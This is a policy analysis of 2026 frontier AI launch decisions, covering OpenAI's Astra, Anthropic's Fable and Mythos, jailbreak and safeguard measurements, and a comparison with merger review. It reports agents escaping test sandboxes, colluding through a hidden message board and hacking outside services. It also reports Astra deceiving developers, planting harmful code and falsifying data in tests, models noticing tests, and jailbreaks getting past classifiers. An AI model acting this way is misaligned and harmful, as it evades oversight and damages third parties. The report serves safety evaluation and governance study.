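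A decision left to leaders' discretion is also easy to reverse. No rule set out in advance how good the safeguards had to be before a general release, so in June nobody outside the company could check whether they were good enough. Anthropic may well have been right in both April and June, but a different chief executive, or the same one with a rival a week from launch, could have released the model in April on the same test results.

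### When an outsider can say no

The government's intervention is a rare case in which someone outside the company could stop a model. The government kept Fable offline for 19 days, then accepted a new classifier and promises of closer cooperation. This suggests that reviewers' lack of power is not the only reason reviews usually reshape launches rather than block them.

But officials never seem to have wanted that. Sacks said from the start that he hoped Fable would return once Anthropic had fixed it, and a White House official told Axios that the administration's "number one priority is innovation". A regulator less concerned with the industry's growth might have asked for more.

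The government's uncertain legal authority may also have encouraged it to settle. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely does not count as an export. To restrict Fable, it had to take the opposite view. One of Anthropic's customers had already sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* called the order's breadth unprecedented.

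The power to stop launches still made a difference. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards within weeks of the order, and OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 without an order, so this power can affect launches even when nobody uses it.

Some of the changes have lasted. In December 2026 Anthropic still sells its top model in two forms, Fable 5.2 for everyone and Mythos 5.2 for vetted security and biology specialists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public waited 63 days for most of what a Mythos-class model can do, but eight months after the first announcement people still cannot freely use the hacking capabilities that led Anthropic to hold the model back.

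## What happened when OpenAI's Astra reached the highest risk level?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after it first announced that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. No OpenAI model had reached that level before, and it is the only level at which the company's rules call for a halt to further development, so the grounds for blocking this launch were stronger than for any earlier one. OpenAI instead paused part of its research, added safeguards, and limited the strongest hacking functions to vetted users.

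### The break-in that came first

The July break-in at Hugging Face shaped how OpenAI handled Astra, although the company says the model played no part in it. The break-in happened during tests on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual product safeguards for the tests. It later reported that some agents found ways onto the internet and shared them on an improvised message board, which helped other agents get online too.

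By 4 July the agents' activity had knocked out an internal server. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one known route and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. Then the cybersecurity tests resumed. This was probably a missed chance to find out what the agents were doing.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models had hacked four other services as well as Hugging Face. The agents had been cooperating for months through a board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk workloads".

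According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta had reported escapes similar to OpenAI's. The UK's AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. So when Astra's test results came in, OpenAI already had good reason to think a strong hacking model could do harm before any customer used it.

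### From warning to launch

| Date in 2026 | Training and internal work | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses Astra work that misses stricter controls | OpenAI plans a delay |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause, with its largest run still on hold | No date |
| 28 August | The largest run restarts | No date |
| 1 September | Some small experimental runs are still on hold | OpenAI designates Astra Critical and promises it "soon" |
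| 3 September | Work continues under the stricter controls | Astra launches |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops one run, then pauses most work on its top models | Two cheaper models launch on 22 September |
| 1 October | The pause ends | |

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It began to isolate its test environments, encrypt the model's weights and monitor every use of Astra as an agent. Any Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls had to wait. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

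An accident, the Hugging Face break-in, seems to have caused the two-week training pause that got most of the attention, and the finding about Astra added restrictions to it. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, after the break-in to strengthen its training systems. In August the company had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reported. Both statements can be true, since the safeguards went well beyond the pause.

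Right after the break-in, OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting.

The run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra. Holding it back delayed those versions, but not the model that went on sale six days later.

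### The evidence that Astra was Critical

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra may have learned about these flaws in training, which makes the score weaker evidence of its ability. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found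 and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

The most convincing evidence came from a trial that OpenAI's own security experts ran. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two successes:

- Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the defences in the real product, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release. It needed another 12 hours.
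- It developed an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system, in under 12 hours.

Tests by an outside firm, Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

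OpenAI's definition of the highest risk level requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the company described success against only one browser and one operating system. On the published evidence, Astra was arguably a borderline case. OpenAI was right to choose the higher level anyway, because the model had broken into two major products on its own.

### Safeguards against users and against the model

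OpenAI prepared for the risk that a criminal would use Astra and the risk that Astra would do damage without anyone asking it to. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the tests the company published. These tests all measured the models without the full set of safeguards that customers get.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests written as jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
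| Tried to attack off-limits targets during very hard hacking tasks | 56% | None |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused harm or acted without permission in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated staff tasks | 73 | 34 |

The refusal comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage. Automated attackers wrote the jailbreaks to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so Sol was bound to do badly. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra's result doesn't just reflect training against the same attackers. About one request in twelve still got past Astra itself, so the safeguards depend heavily on the classifiers behind it.

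OpenAI also tested the combined system. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the computing for the model under attack. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies then found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

OpenAI added the test with off-limits targets in direct response to Hugging Face. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model that got stuck would attack that instead. Sol did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on traps of this kind, which makes the result more impressive, but the test covered only two planted services. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system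 card's warnings that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove a model is reliable elsewhere.

Monitoring required more computing than any other safeguard. OpenAI estimated that monitoring during training and evaluation takes about 20% as much computing as the work it covers, while the leanest misuse classifiers that Anthropic has described add roughly 1%. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. For the public product, OpenAI built a similar system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions as it works and can pause or stop a task that looks unauthorised, though some harm may occur before it does. OpenAI released Astra knowing that its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, as the company disclosed on launch day in its *Safety overview* (2026).

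### Who gets the hacking functions

The largest change to the launch was restricted access. OpenAI planned to allow advanced cybersecurity work first for a small group of testers, then for more defenders through Daybreak Blue, a tier of its programme for vetted users.

OpenAI's tests suggest that the two versions differ widely. The standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, which defenders use to prove that a flaw is serious, while Astra with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For authorised practice attacks on a company's systems, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even vetted users face limits, since Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks.

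So most customers got a Critical model without most of its Critical abilities, as long as the safeguards hold. This is close to what Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June, and it has a similar drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate security work by businesses and public agencies. The safeguards could also interrupt tasks unrelated to security, especially long ones. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task that runs through another company's software stops.

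### Less comfortable results from outside

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would stay within the rules of a difficult hacking contest when the internet seemed to be open by accident. The institute simulated everything, so Astra could not reach a real system. In 60 of 499 runs where the rules did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets. In some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers, or made honest contributions to a project to build trust before trying to slip in harmful code. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, Astra took malicious actions in 2 of 500 runs.

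The first of these rates is 12%, for a model that never touched the off-limits targets in OpenAI's own test. The institute's scenario is also fairly similar to what happened in July, when agents facing very hard problems attacked outside companies. Clearer instructions helped a lot, but people often forget to write down every rule.

Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the results are much less worrying. When OpenAI launched the model, the institute was still running experiments to find out whether this was so.

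Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence in either direction.

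OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings in its system card. But two of its outside testers had said, in effect, that they could not yet tell how Astra would behave outside a test. OpenAI would have had a better idea if it had waited for the institute's follow-up experiments.

### Did OpenAI follow its halt clause?

The 2025 framework's halt clause applies until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never published a separate document called a Critical standard, so whether it met this condition depends on what counts as the standard.

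OpenAI described its safeguards in stages over four weeks. Its announcement on 7 August listed security controls for developing Astra. On 18 August it described stronger requirements for isolating untrusted code, cutting off risky work from the internet and continually testing its own defences. In a post on 1 September, it came closest to setting a standard for release, stating that safeguards must "robustly prevent" criminals from using Astra to attack well-defended critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

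In the same post, OpenAI designated Astra Critical and judged that its safeguards already reduced the risk enough for release. Outsiders therefore first saw the requirement on the same day as the finding that Astra met it. OpenAI gave no pass mark, such as a minimum refusal rate or a number of hours a skilled attacker should need. The system card adds three disasters the company planned for: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at major financial institutions costing billions of dollars. These scenarios are sensible, but readers can't use them to check whether the safeguards were good enough.

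OpenAI did not name the people who wrote the requirements. An internal report on the safeguards, prepared by its staff, informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The company published a summary of the report, without details that might help attackers, but it did not publish the recommendation, so outsiders can't tell whether the group was unanimous, attached conditions or wanted more time. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep technical details secret, but it hardly applies to a sentence on what the group advised.

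Whether OpenAI complied with the clause also depends on when Astra became Critical. If that happened on 1 September, the controls already existed and no halt was needed. But OpenAI's policy has been to treat a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule this out, and from 7 August it could not rule this out for Astra. By that standard, all development should have stopped until the company had specified its controls. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet those controls, and some Astra training and evaluation continued. The company could answer that it specified the controls on the day it announced the finding, so the required halt ended immediately.

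OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its rule. The rule made the company write down stricter controls and stop work that didn't meet them, but it set no minimum length for the halt.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during the review. The rewrite was under way by 18 August because OpenAI wanted rules that covered training as well as release. The new rules did not come until November, so OpenAI launched its first Critical model under the old framework, which it considered too narrow. It did add protections that the old text did not spell out, so this was less of a loophole than it might seem.

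### Why training stopped longer than the launch

On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental training runs for safety reasons while it prepared to offer Astra to the public.

There is a reasonable explanation for the longer pause in training. A model in training is still learning to refuse dangerous requests and respect limits. It may also practise hacking with its safeguards off, on computers connected to the company's own systems. Customers get the finished model, with monitoring on and most of the hacking functions blocked. OpenAI tested the product safeguards it had in July and believes they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, training was riskier than customer use.

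This order also suited OpenAI commercially, because a finished model earns money as soon as it goes on sale, while delaying a training run mostly costs the company later. OpenAI's explanation for pausing training is convincing, but it does not show that four weeks was enough to prepare the launch.

### The second escape

The new controls failed on 20 September, 17 days after the launch. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

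Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's August procedure allowed 30 minutes for the most serious alerts, so either this alert did not get that priority or people did not follow the procedure. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient.

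OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before work could resume, it required further attacks on the system by its own testers and proof that it had closed the gap. The company later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause ended on 1 October. This pause was shorter than the summer pause but covered more work, since smaller training runs and evaluations had continued in August.

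The pause did not cover products. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models related to Astra, and rated both High rather than Critical. A week later, with the pause still in force, it added a safety appendix for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The gap was in a training system, so OpenAI had no obvious need to withdraw any products. Still, it had just learned that one assumption in a recent safety case was wrong and that an automatic shutdown could fail. This would have been a good time to delay new agents and check its other assumptions. It may have checked them without announcing it.

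### Restraint or a deadline met?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a positive sign and a possible model for other companies. She argued that a pause should last long enough to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and believed more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported both views and listed four recent departures, including the company's head of safety systems.

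OpenAI took a competitive risk by pausing. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI also spent heavily on the new systems. Experts told Fortune that the computing for investigating the break-in alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the lost research time was probably worth much more.

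The sceptical view is that OpenAI slowed down only for as long as its release plans allowed. Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping, that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that nothing guaranteed they would take enough time. Freedman himself expected the length of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models behave as intended, a question Astra's outside testers had left open.

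OpenAI did not publish a deadline, and on 1 September it declined to give a launch date. But when it announced its first Critical designation, it also said it had decided that the safeguards were sufficient. It launched Astra two days later, while the AI Security Institute was still investigating. This looks more like a company finishing its launch preparations than one deciding whether to launch.

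On the other hand, if OpenAI had cared only about its schedule, it could have pointed to Irregular's failed attacks on hardened targets and rated Astra as High, like Sol before it. It would then have had less reason to encrypt the model's weights, monitor all of its tool use or hold back so much from paying customers. OpenAI seems to have been serious about making Astra safer, but nothing it published suggests that it seriously considered not releasing the model.

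## Is adding safeguards usually the right answer to the risk?

Adding safeguards is usually better than refusing a launch, provided the safeguards remove most of the expected harm. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the best safeguards hold up fairly well against amateurs, especially in biology. The evidence is weaker for hacking, and some companies' safeguards are so easy to get past that adding them does little to reduce the risk.

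### Weighing benefit against harm

For most of the dangers that reviewers find, blocking the dangerous uses is better than refusing to launch, if the company can do so. Nearly everyone who uses a frontier model wants help with something harmless, such as fixing code or drafting a letter, and refusing to launch would deny all of them the model to stop a few people.

Let B be the benefit of releasing the model, and H the expected harm of releasing it without safeguards, which means the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Safeguards remove a share r of that harm, but they also remove a share f of the benefit, for example by blocking legitimate questions. Refusing to release the model brings neither benefit nor harm, so releasing it with safeguards is better when (1 − f)B is greater than (1 − r)H.

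Suppose, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, that a launch without safeguards would bring 100 of benefit and 400 of harm, and that safeguards would reduce the benefit to 90. If they remove 95% of the harm, 20 remains and the launch is worth 70. If they remove only 70%, 120 remains and the launch is worth −30, which is worse than refusing it. The launch breaks even when the safeguards remove 77.5% of the harm, because the remaining harm is then also 90.

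| Choice | f | r | Benefit kept | Harm left | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release unchanged | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | −300 |
| Release with weaker safeguards | 0.1 | 0.7 | 90 | 120 | −30 |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 0.1 | 0.95 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Release to vetted users only | 0.6 | 0.98 | 40 | 8 | 32 |

The last row assumes that restricting access removes 60% of the benefit and 98% of the harm. On these numbers, a company that has only the weaker safeguards should restrict access rather than refuse to launch or release to everyone. Companies have many ways to change a launch, and refusing is the right choice only if it is better than all of them.

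The argument depends mainly on r. In this example, a percentage point of r matters four times as much as a percentage point of f. If the company halved the burden on legitimate users, the turning point would fall only from 0.775 to about 0.76.

The calculation also adds up benefits and harms as though they fell on the same people. The company and its customers get most of the benefit, while the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never have used the model. Executives who think mostly about their own customers will therefore accept a lower r than they should.

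### How much harm do safeguards remove?

No test measures r directly. Testers can find out how long it takes to get past a safeguard, but r also depends on who tries, how persistent they are, and whether the answers would have led to an attack.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers models released up to October 2025. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but finding them was getting harder. On one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that unlocked answers on biological misuse. On another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new technique.

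Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues had outsiders attack the company's newer classifiers through a bounty programme for about 1,700 hours, in roughly 198,000 attempts. The attackers found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find. A flaw counted as serious if a technique got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Attackers had found 13 such flaws in an older system in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times as many per attempt. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

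Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with a less capable model. Two of the techniques in the paper cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This lowers the remaining harm, though the gap between the two scores suggests that a better technique might reduce the model's capability less.

Protection against jailbreaks varies widely between companies. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a subject. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to break xAI's Grok 4.5 in every subject tested, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated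 that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

Those prices assume an attacker with little skill who combines known tricks, and skilled people do better. Less than three weeks earlier, Kahn (2026) had reported in Fortune that AISI broke the same model family's protections against hacking. OpenAI may have fixed those flaws before FAR.AI ran its tests, but the two results are compatible even if it hadn't. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described AISI's testers getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

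Companies also protect some subjects much better than others. AISI usually found models' protections much easier to break outside biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. In November 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*).

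The newest figures are better than those of 2024 but still well above zero. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt on biological weapons succeeds as 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after 24 tries on the first model and 11 on the second. However, one bad answer is far from enough to make a weapon, and a company has a chance to notice and ban someone who keeps trying.

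The value of r depends on the mix of attackers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safeguards prevent 99% of the harm from amateurs and half of the harm from experts. If amateurs account for 80% of the expected harm, r is about 0.89, well above the turning point in the example. If each group accounts for half, r is about 0.75, and the company should refuse or restrict access.

Safeguards deserve more trust in biology than in hacking, probably mainly because the people they need to stop are less able to find a jailbreak. The worry about biological weapons is largely that a model will help many people who couldn't otherwise make one, whereas many hackers are already skilled enough to look for jailbreaks themselves. AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to protect, and hacking has many because defenders need the same skills. But even in biology, one expert who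 publishes a working jailbreak gives it to every amateur until the company fixes it.

Restricted access avoids part of this problem, since no classifier is needed to distinguish a vetted bank from a criminal. Most of the public evidence is about the difference between the two versions of a model, such as Astra's very different completion rates for ordinary and vetted users. There is little evidence on how often companies approve the wrong user, though the dispute over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos suggests that this can happen. The public version must also withstand jailbreaks, because it usually still has the restricted abilities.

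The burden on users, f, is low on average but high for some people. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused one request in 2,000, which most customers would never notice. But f was much closer to 1 for a biologist whose questions mostly went to an older model after Fable 5 launched.

### Learning from a staged release

A limited release also shows developers uses that testers didn't think of, as happened when Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview. It can reveal new jailbreaks too. Anthropic described a method in which a model writes many variations on a newly discovered attack and the company trains its classifiers on them. This greatly reduced the success of similar attacks and helped somewhat against different ones.

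But a company can learn only from problems it hears about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has direct experience of the problem. Criminals who find jailbreaks have even less reason to report them.

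Learning from accidents is a good plan only when the accidents are small. A company can release a model, watch it write some phishing emails and improve its filters. If the danger is an engineered virus, the first clear sign that a safeguard failed might be an outbreak. The chance to learn from accidents is therefore a much better argument for a small first release than for a general one.

### Giving defenders a head start

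Refusing a launch also denies defenders the kind of head start that Project Glasswing gave them. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about a dangerous ability and when malicious people can use it. Strong safeguards on the best models can lengthen this period even if they can't prevent misuse forever.

This is one of the better arguments against an outright refusal, but it supports restricted access more than a general release with classifiers. The people who maintain operating systems and banking software can get most of the defensive benefit while the public waits. In the table's terms, vetting may lose much less than 60% of the benefit when the main benefit is defence.

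How much defenders gain also depends on how quickly they can act. A software company may fix a flaw within days, although its customers often take much longer to install the update. Preparing for a new biological threat could mean developing a vaccine and stockpiling supplies. A few months' head start helps less there, so an AI company can't assume that what worked for hacking will work for biology.

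### If a rival releases anyway

Refusing to launch a model prevents less harm if another company soon releases a similar one. The marginal-risk clauses in the companies' rules are based on this argument. It is strongest for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) argued that freely available models had made it pointless to argue about restricting Anthropic's model. A month later, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

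On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI tested, matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The open models were also cheaper. A long run of the simulated attack cost roughly $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

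Still, a lag of several months has some value, because defenders probably get extra time if a company at the frontier holds back a model. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US government's testing centre, found it significantly below the latest frontier models.

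The argument from rivals is therefore weakest for the world's most capable model, because nobody else offers the same abilities yet. That is also the model whose review matters most. The argument is much more persuasive for a company that is catching up.

People who use this argument also tend to apply it only to the harm. If a rival's model would cause much of the harm anyway, it would also provide much of the benefit, because customers could use that model instead. If a rival would replace half of each, a launch that was worth −30 is now worth −15, which is still worse than refusing. The argument changes the answer only if rivals would replace more of the harm than of the benefit.

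FAR.AI's results suggest that a would-be attacker whom Fable refuses could turn to Grok, so a weakly protected rival might enable most of the harm that Fable's safeguards prevent, up to the limit of the rival's ability. A careful company can then reasonably say that its well-protected model adds little danger. But a company with poor safeguards could make the same argument by pointing to another such company, and if each does so, they all release and none has a reason to improve its safeguards.

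### Where the calculation can go wrong

Reviewers have to estimate both H and r, and their tests leave a lot of doubt about both. AISI found that people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus when they used frontier models rather than only the internet. But nobody knows how many such people would try to hurt anyone, or how many would fail in the laboratory.

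A model may also become more dangerous after its review. In late 2024, better supporting software from outside developers raised models' average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40%. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. In more than 2,700 records of past tests, it found no sign of models planning to do so unprompted, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and behaved differently.

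Doubt of this kind mostly favours waiting over refusing. If r in the example is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.6, the launch is worth either 70 or −70, which averages to zero. If the company can find out which value is right before deciding, it can release in the good case and refuse in the bad one, which is worth 35 on average before subtracting any losses from delay. A company that launches while an important test is still running gives up this advantage. But waiting helps only if the company would refuse after a bad result.

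Rare disasters are harder to deal with because there are no past cases from which to estimate their probability precisely. An H of 400 could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does 400,000 units of harm. If the true chance is 1 in 100, H is 4,000, and the safeguards have to remove almost 98% of the harm to justify the launch. Safeguards that remove 95%, which made the launch worth 70 before, now leave it at −110. For such a danger, a company needs either a very high r or a good reason to believe that its estimate of H is not ten times too low.

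Small risks also add up across launches. Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models by early December 2026. If each of 78 launches carried an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe after safeguards (an invented figure), the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 32%. If each launch is worth making, the whole series is too, unless a single disaster could wipe out the benefits of all the others. No company's review of one model will show the combined risk.

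Releasing a model's weights is the clearest exception to the case for reshaping launches, because the developer loses control of most safeguards once people have copies. AISI adds that users can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse, so over time the safeguards may do almost nothing to reduce the risk from determined users. AISI has seen early evidence that removing harmful material from the training data keeps a model from learning some dangerous abilities, but it is unclear how well this works in practice. Without such a method, a company with a very dangerous model should not release the weights. It can still offer the model through its own servers, so withholding the weights need not block the whole product.

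Finally, conditions on a launch don't prevent harm that happens during testing or staff use, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Such harm can happen more than once. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, all from 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking challenge. But refusing to launch wouldn't prevent this kind of harm either, so it doesn't favour either reshaping a launch or blocking it.

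### Fields where reviewers can legally refuse

If reviewers rarely refuse even when the law allows it, a low number of blocked AI launches is weak evidence that something is wrong. The European Commission's review of large mergers is a useful comparison because the Commission keeps detailed counts of its decisions.

The Commission must prohibit a merger that would significantly harm competition unless the companies offer changes that remove the problem. It doesn't need a court's permission. Yet according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), it has prohibited only 33 of the almost 10,000 mergers notified since 1990, or about one in 300.

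There have been even fewer refusals in recent years. In 2024 the Commission approved 398 mergers, eight of them with conditions, and prohibited none, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reports on rigorous enforcement of its policy*. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* reports 324 decisions in 2025 and again no prohibitions.

These totals make refusal look rarer than it is in difficult cases, because most mergers raise no concern. Of the 398 approvals in 2024, 351 went through a simplified procedure. *Supplementary memorandum* (Petite and Lowe, 2007), by two senior Commission officials, gives the Commission's figures for 1990 to 2006 and separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

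| Outcome, 1990–2006 | After a first review | After an in-depth investigation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without conditions | 2,797 | 32 | 2,829 |
| Approval with conditions | 140 | 79 | 219 |
| Prohibition | None | 19 | 19 |

Overall, the Commission imposed conditions more than 11 times as often as it refused. Among the cases that worried it enough to investigate in depth, it refused about one in seven and approved most of the rest with conditions.

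Companies also gave up some mergers before the Commission could refuse them. The European Commission's statistics show that companies withdrew 28 more notifications during in-depth investigations in the same years. If the Commission would have refused all of those mergers, the share of hard cases that failed rises to about 30%. Some companies surely withdrew for other reasons or came back with a new plan, so the true share is probably between the figure for prohibitions alone and 30%. Withdrawals remain common. WilmerHale's *EU Merger Control* (2025) counted nine in 2024, when the Commission prohibited no mergers.

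The hard cases are the better comparison for frontier models, since a review that leads to new safeguards has usually found something to worry about. The public record since 2019 includes ten changed launches and one possible block. At the Commission's rate of one in seven, 11 cases would produce one or two refusals, and at 30%, about three. The number of AI blocks is a little low, but there are too few cases to say much more. The comparison does suggest that conditions are the normal result of a review even when the reviewer has a real veto.

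The comparison fails in at least two ways. The Commission is independent of the companies it reviews. Also, a bad merger raises prices or reduces choice but is rarely catastrophic, so the Commission can reasonably tolerate more mistakes than an AI reviewer should.

The Commission's conditions also differ from most AI safeguards, which by its standards are the less reliable kind of remedy. The Commission prefers structural remedies, such as selling part of a business, to promises about future behaviour, and all eight conditional approvals in 2024 required a sale. A completed sale doesn't need continued monitoring. A classifier is more like a promise about behaviour, because it protects people only while the company maintains it and attackers fail to get round it.

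Under US federal rules, a research ethics board can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it, and the institution's officials can't approve a study that the board has rejected. Requiring changes makes sense for the same reason as with AI, since a researcher can often fix a consent form or a risky procedure and keep the study. But a study usually affects a limited number of people who have agreed to take part, and the board can suspend it if something goes wrong. The people at risk from a weapons-capable model haven't agreed to that risk, and suspending the model can't undo what an attacker has already learned from it.

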